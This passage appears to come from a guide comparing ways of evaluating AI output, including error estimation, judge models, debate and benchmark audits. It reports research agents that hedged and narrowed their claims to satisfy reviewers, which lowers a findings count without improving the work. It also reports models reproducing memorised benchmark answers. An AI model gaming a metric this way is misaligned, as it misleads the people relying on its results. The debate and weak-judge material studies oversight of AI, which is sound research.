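Zubeldia and colleagues didn't measure much of what people want from a reviewer, such as the ability to judge a paper's novelty or importance, notice a missing control group, or tell whether the experiments were adequate. These judgments often have no agreed answer to score against. Planted edits also can't represent an error that an author has made consistently from the raw data onwards.

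These studies also do little to test whether reviewers find hidden assumptions. Most of the planted errors are false or contradictory statements, although Litvak's categories included causal inference and generalisation, where hidden assumptions are common. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would question, for example, whether merged changes are a good measure of work shipped. All of the tests used research papers, so the rates may not hold for a business report or a legal opinion.

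### Estimating how many errors remain

For an ordinary text, the overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of the total number of errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real errors and another, working separately, finds 10. Six errors are on both lists. The second reviewer has therefore found 6 of the 12 errors that the first one found, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If its 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20:

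$$\text{estimated total}=\frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Because these counts are small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

False alarms distort the estimate, so someone has to check the findings first. If three of the first reviewer's findings were wrong and the second reviewer hadn't reported them, the estimate would fall to 9 × 10 / 6 = 15. The reviewers also need the same assignment. If one checks only numbers and the other only citations, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be far too high.

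With two similar reviewers, the problem is usually the opposite. The formula is right only if the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Suppose a text has 10 easy errors and 40 hard ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any given easy error and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
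| In the text | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Found by each reviewer, on average | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by both, on average | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The formula gives 12 × 12 / 6.8, or about 21 errors in total. The reviewers have found about 17 different ones, which would leave 4, but 33 actually remain. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find the easy errors, so their lists overlap a lot, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of the total.

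In general, if a text has $N$ errors and the reviewers' detection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula gives roughly

$$N\times\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+c}$$

Here $c$ is the share of errors that both reviewers find minus $p_1p_2$, the share expected if their detections were independent. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, $c$ is positive and the estimate is too low.

The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues shows how much this can matter in practice, because the true number of errors is known. Of the 177 errors in astrophysics, Skepthical found 125 and Claude Code with detailed instructions found 108. The correlation between their detections was only 0.27, near the low end of the range for pairs of reviewers in the study (0.2 to 0.54). That implies that both systems found about 87 of the same errors. The formula then gives a total of about 155, which is fairly close to 177. But the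 two systems had already found about 146 different errors between them, so someone relying on the formula would expect about 9 more when about 31 remained.

The 4 remaining errors in the first example are therefore better read as a minimum. A third reviewer with different knowledge, such as a specialist who has worked with the same kind of data, can find some of the errors that neither of the first two could. Adding more reviewers of the same kind won't necessarily help. In Litvak's test, nobody listed the seven omissions, so comparing the lists could not have shown that they existed.

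## Comparing adversarial review with other evaluation methods

People evaluate AI output in several ways, and each provides different information. The function that was supposed to open only files inside `/safedir` illustrates the differences. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, might show that the model that wrote the function solves 70% of programming problems, but this function could be one of its failures. A software test could confirm that the function refuses `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. A judge model might give it 7 out of 10. An experienced colleague might ask why the program accepts file paths from strangers at all. An adversarial reviewer would report that the function opens `/safedir_backup/keys.txt`, which is outside the permitted directory.

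These results don't conflict. The test passes because whoever wrote it was thinking of "..", and a neighbouring directory never occurred to them.

| Method | Inputs | Cost | Repeatability | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Many tasks with known answers | High to build, low to run | High, if the settings stay the same | A model's average performance on those tasks | Whether one particular answer is right |
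| Software test | A program and the expected result for each case | Time to write it, almost nothing to rerun | Very high | Whether the program behaves as expected in those cases | What happens in other cases, or whether the expectation was right |
| Judge model or rubric | An output and a scoring guide | Low | Moderate | Which of many outputs looks best | What to change |
| Human peer review | The work and a willing expert | Hours of the expert's time | Low | Whether the work is original, important and convincing | That every detail is correct |
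| Adversarial review | The work, the task and preferably the sources | Under $1 to about $25 with a model, plus the time to check findings | Low | Specific faults in one piece of work | Average quality, overall merit or the absence of faults |
| Debate (explained below) | Two rival answers, two debaters and a judge | Several model responses, plus the judge's time | Depends on the judge | Which answer has the better case | Faults that neither side gains by mentioning |

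The low rating for peer review comes from two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In each, two committees reviewed the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, then 125 of the papers each accepted, or half, were rejected by the other.

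### AI and human reviews at AAAI-26

The AI conference AAAI-26 made it possible to compare AI and human reviews, because all 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track received one AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of the people involved.

The system, which could run code and search the web, looked for problems in five stages: story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the use of its models. The AI reviews were labelled as such, listed strengths as well as weaknesses, and gave no score or recommendation.

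Authors and committee members rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and the survey collected 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest differences in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three. Respondents thought they overemphasized minor issues more (0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and gave slightly more bad advice (0.11). CriticGPT had similar strengths and weaknesses compared with human reviewers.

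The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so if authors are harsher in general, human reviews would look worse in a pooled average. Authors may also have resented human reviews that came with a low score, whereas the AI reviews included no scores. The preference for AI reviews was indeed stronger among authors than among committee members.

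Committee members thought the AI and human reviews complemented each other. About 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews assessed novelty and importance poorly, which are the main things a conference needs its reviewers to judge.

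These results all measure opinion. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It found 64% of them and a single prompt found 43%, but no human reviewers took the same test. The pilot therefore shows that many people found the AI reviews useful, but not whether people or the system found more of the errors in the submitted papers.

### Research that ran but failed

Kirgis and colleagues looked at merit more directly. They gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tabular data expects. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments.

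The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and a script to reproduce every result. The work might well have passed software tests, but the original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". They criticized the choice of data, unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow.

In one paper, an agent tried six hand-designed statistics from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this step "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had also objected that six statistics couldn't establish such a general conclusion. The reviewer had found the hidden assumption that the six were representative of everything the agent could have tried.

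The agents responded poorly to the AI reviews, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered decisive but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents treated all the problems as about equally important, and added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. The AI reviewers' verdicts were also too mild, mostly "weak reject". One public reviewing service recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight.

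Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders also had their own preferred approach. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The experiment also doesn't show that the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

### Judge models that approve too much

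A judge model can compare thousands of outputs for little money, but it may be poor at noticing bad ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 14 models write feedback for students on 366 faulty Python programs from school assignments, then having the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the comments from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed.

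Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. About 7.5% of the labelled comments were invalid, so for a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25%, 1,000 comments would divide like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 925 valid comments | 888 | 37 |
| 75 invalid comments | 56 | 19 |

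The judge classifies 907 of the 1,000 comments correctly, fewer than the 925 that a program accepting every comment would classify correctly. If the judge's rejections were treated as findings, they would have a detection rate of 25% and a precision of 34%.

A majority vote of the 14 judges did no better, rejecting only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto instead, in which four votes are enough to reject a comment. This raised the share to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid comments. In the example, the veto would reject 23 of the 75 invalid comments instead of 14, so more than two-thirds would still get through. The four-vote threshold also depended on human labels, and another task might need a different one.

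The veto works because these judges mostly err towards approval. Where judges are too strict, as GPT-4o was in some of Jin and Chen's tests, a veto would do harm. In an adversarial review, it makes more sense to treat a minority objection as a reason to check the passage than as a verdict.

If the aim is only to estimate how often a model gives valid answers, a calculation can correct for the judges' bias. Let $g$ be the true share of valid outputs, $v^+$ the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and $v^-$ the share of invalid ones that it rejects. The share of all outputs that the judge accepts is

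$$P=g\,v^+ +(1-g)(1-v^-)\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{P+v^- -1}{v^+ +v^- -1}$$

In the example, the judge accepts 94.4% of the comments. With $v^+=0.96$ and $v^-=0.25$, the formula gives 0.194/0.21, or about 92%, which is close to the true 92.5%. Because the denominator is small, a change of one percentage point in $P$ moves the answer by almost five. Jain and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by fitting all 14 models' judgements together. With five human-labelled sets for calibration, their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. Someone about to send the comments to students needs to know which 75 are wrong, and even a perfect estimate of this kind wouldn't identify them.

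Judges that pick the better of two answers can also be swayed by the order in which the answers appear. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the more accurate judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A much smaller model changed 32%. Larger juries didn't solve the problem of unreliable judges, because the votes were strongly correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, the average of nine votes is about as informative as 1.4 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.7)).

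### Debate before a judge

The closest alternative to a single reviewer is a debate, in which two models defend rival answers and a judge chooses between them. For the clinic report, one debater might argue that text-message reminders caused the fall in missed appointments, and the other that online cancellation did. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge, who may know less than either debater, only has to decide which of them made the stronger case.

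*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't.

1. Two copies of a model received opposite answers to defend, one right and one wrong.
2. They argued for three rounds, and each saw the other's earlier arguments.
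3. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, so the judge could trust it.
4. The judge read the transcript and picked an answer.

In another condition, a single adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time.

| Help for the judge | Human judges right | Model judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
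| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

A judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time, so the model judges' 54% is poor. More persuasive advisers also made model judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, apparently because the truth is easier to argue for when someone is attacking the lies. Strong model judges did better still when they could read the story, with 92.5% accuracy. Debate is therefore mainly useful when the judge can't examine the evidence or wouldn't understand it.

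Debate outperformed the single adviser in this experiment, but that doesn't show it would outperform an adversarial reviewer, which has a different task. The adviser defends an assigned answer, while a reviewer attacks an existing one and can report that it found nothing wrong. Like the adviser, a reviewer working alone can mislead, because it can make a persuasive but false objection that nobody answers. The refutation step addresses this risk by adding what amounts to a short debate about each finding.

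Later experiments have been less favourable to debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more kinds of task, with weaker models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser who had to defend a randomly assigned answer. It also beat a judge working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

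*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closest to comparing debate with adversarial review. One model answered a question about code or logic, another criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged. The criticism helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. It had no effect in two pairings of models, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge's own checking fell by tens of percentage points after it received the criticism.

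Removing the rounds in which the two sides replied to each other made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate with fewer rounds. All of these tasks had answers that a program could verify, so replies might matter more in an argument about policy, which a judge can't settle by running code. For checkable work, the results are decent evidence that one good critique is enough. They also suggest testing beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

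*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controlled for what judges believed before the debate, so that prior knowledge wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the arguments. Debate helped human judges, while a single adviser barely changed their accuracy (51.25% before and 48.75% after). Results for model judges varied. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Anyone planning to use a model as the judge should therefore test that model first.

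### Reviewing the benchmarks themselves

Benchmark scores also depend on hidden assumptions. With a programming benchmark, people assume, among other things, that the tests accept every correct solution and reject wrong ones, and that the model hasn't already seen the answers. In 2026, reviewers challenged these assumptions in some of the best-known benchmarks and found that many were false.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Three experts independently reviewed each problem in 2024, before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

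One problem asked for a change to how the program pylint handles type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a programmer who solved the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. Another problem's description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked for fixes to three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 selected problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the other 362 weren't audited. If those 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Looking at problems a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it is less suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones, because those are more likely to be among the problems the model passes.

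OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem, and models from Anthropic and Google reproduced comparable details of others. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and so has an interest in how people interpret it, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

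OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the full set). A separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. The 445 tasks that passed the filter didn't get the same scrutiny, so they may include more broken ones.

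Models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, so models must have passed many broken ones. Some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338 (Epoch AI,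 *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

The 5% and 42% figures aren't directly comparable, because the set had grown since 2024 and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and the later review, which found many more errors, used a different kind of reviewer. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, so a second reviewer may well have read the author's solution and found it convincing, as the first one did.

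### Why a count of findings is not a score

Comparing two reports by the number of findings against each can mislead, partly because the number can depend on who does the review. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, two groups reviewed the same 286 tasks, and one found 25% more broken tasks than the other.

Adding precision to Litvak's correction for missed errors allows for false alarms too. If each correct finding describes a different error, then roughly

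$$\text{errors in the text}=\frac{\text{findings}\times\text{precision}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

Suppose one reviewer returns 20 findings on report A, with a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 80%. Another returns 10 findings on report B, with a precision of 90% and a detection rate of 30%. Multiplying findings by precision and dividing by detection rate gives about 12 errors in A and 30 in B, so the report with half as many findings has more than twice as many errors. Using the same reviewer for both reports makes the counts easier to compare, but only if the reports contain similar kinds of error.

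Weighting findings by severity is better than counting them, because one false premise behind the main conclusion is more serious than ten misprints. But someone has to choose the weights, and the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied show how easily a reviewer, or the model reading the review, gets them wrong.

A falling count of findings is also a bad target for revision, because an author can lower it by making claims vaguer or removing them. The agents in that experiment did something like this as they narrowed their claims round after round, and one of the human graders described the result as "dense and heavily hedged". A team that wants a clear measure of progress could plant new errors in a few texts each month and record the share the critic finds, or check a random sample of claims and record the share that fail.

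### Choosing and combining methods

None of these studies compared adversarial review with software tests or a judge model on the same work and budget, or measured whether adding a review to a benchmark improves decisions. The comparison with human peer review is based mostly on opinions. A fair test would give each method the same texts, with errors of known severity, and count the serious errors each found per hour of human time. Until someone runs such a test, the choices below are a judgement based on what each method can show.

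| Situation | Main method | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for thousands of similar tasks | A benchmark made of tasks like the real ones | An adversarial review of some benchmark tasks, including ones that models pass |
| Checking behaviour that someone can specify exactly | Software tests | An adversarial review to look for cases that nobody specified |
| Picking one draft out of many | A judge model that sees each pair in both orders | An adversarial review of the winning draft |
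| Deciding whether to rely on one important report | An adversarial review with access to the sources | A refutation step, then a person who decides |
| Settling a question when the judge can't read all the evidence | A debate with verified quotations | A test of whether the judge does better with the debate than without it |
| Deciding whether work is worth publishing or funding | Human experts | The checked findings of an adversarial review, with the most serious first |

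Using a judge model before a reviewer saves work. The judge can reduce fifty drafts to two with little compute, and the reviewer can then examine only those. The reverse order would require fifty reviews and checking hundreds of findings, mostly on drafts that nobody will use. But a judge that accepts three-quarters of bad outputs shouldn't be the last check before publication.

A reviewer's findings can also improve software tests and benchmarks. If a reviewer discovers that the "/safedir" function opens `/safedir_backup/keys.txt`, a programmer can add that path to the software tests, which will then catch the mistake if it recurs. The same request could go into a benchmark for other models, provided that the benchmark's tests accept any correct repair, regardless of the function's name.
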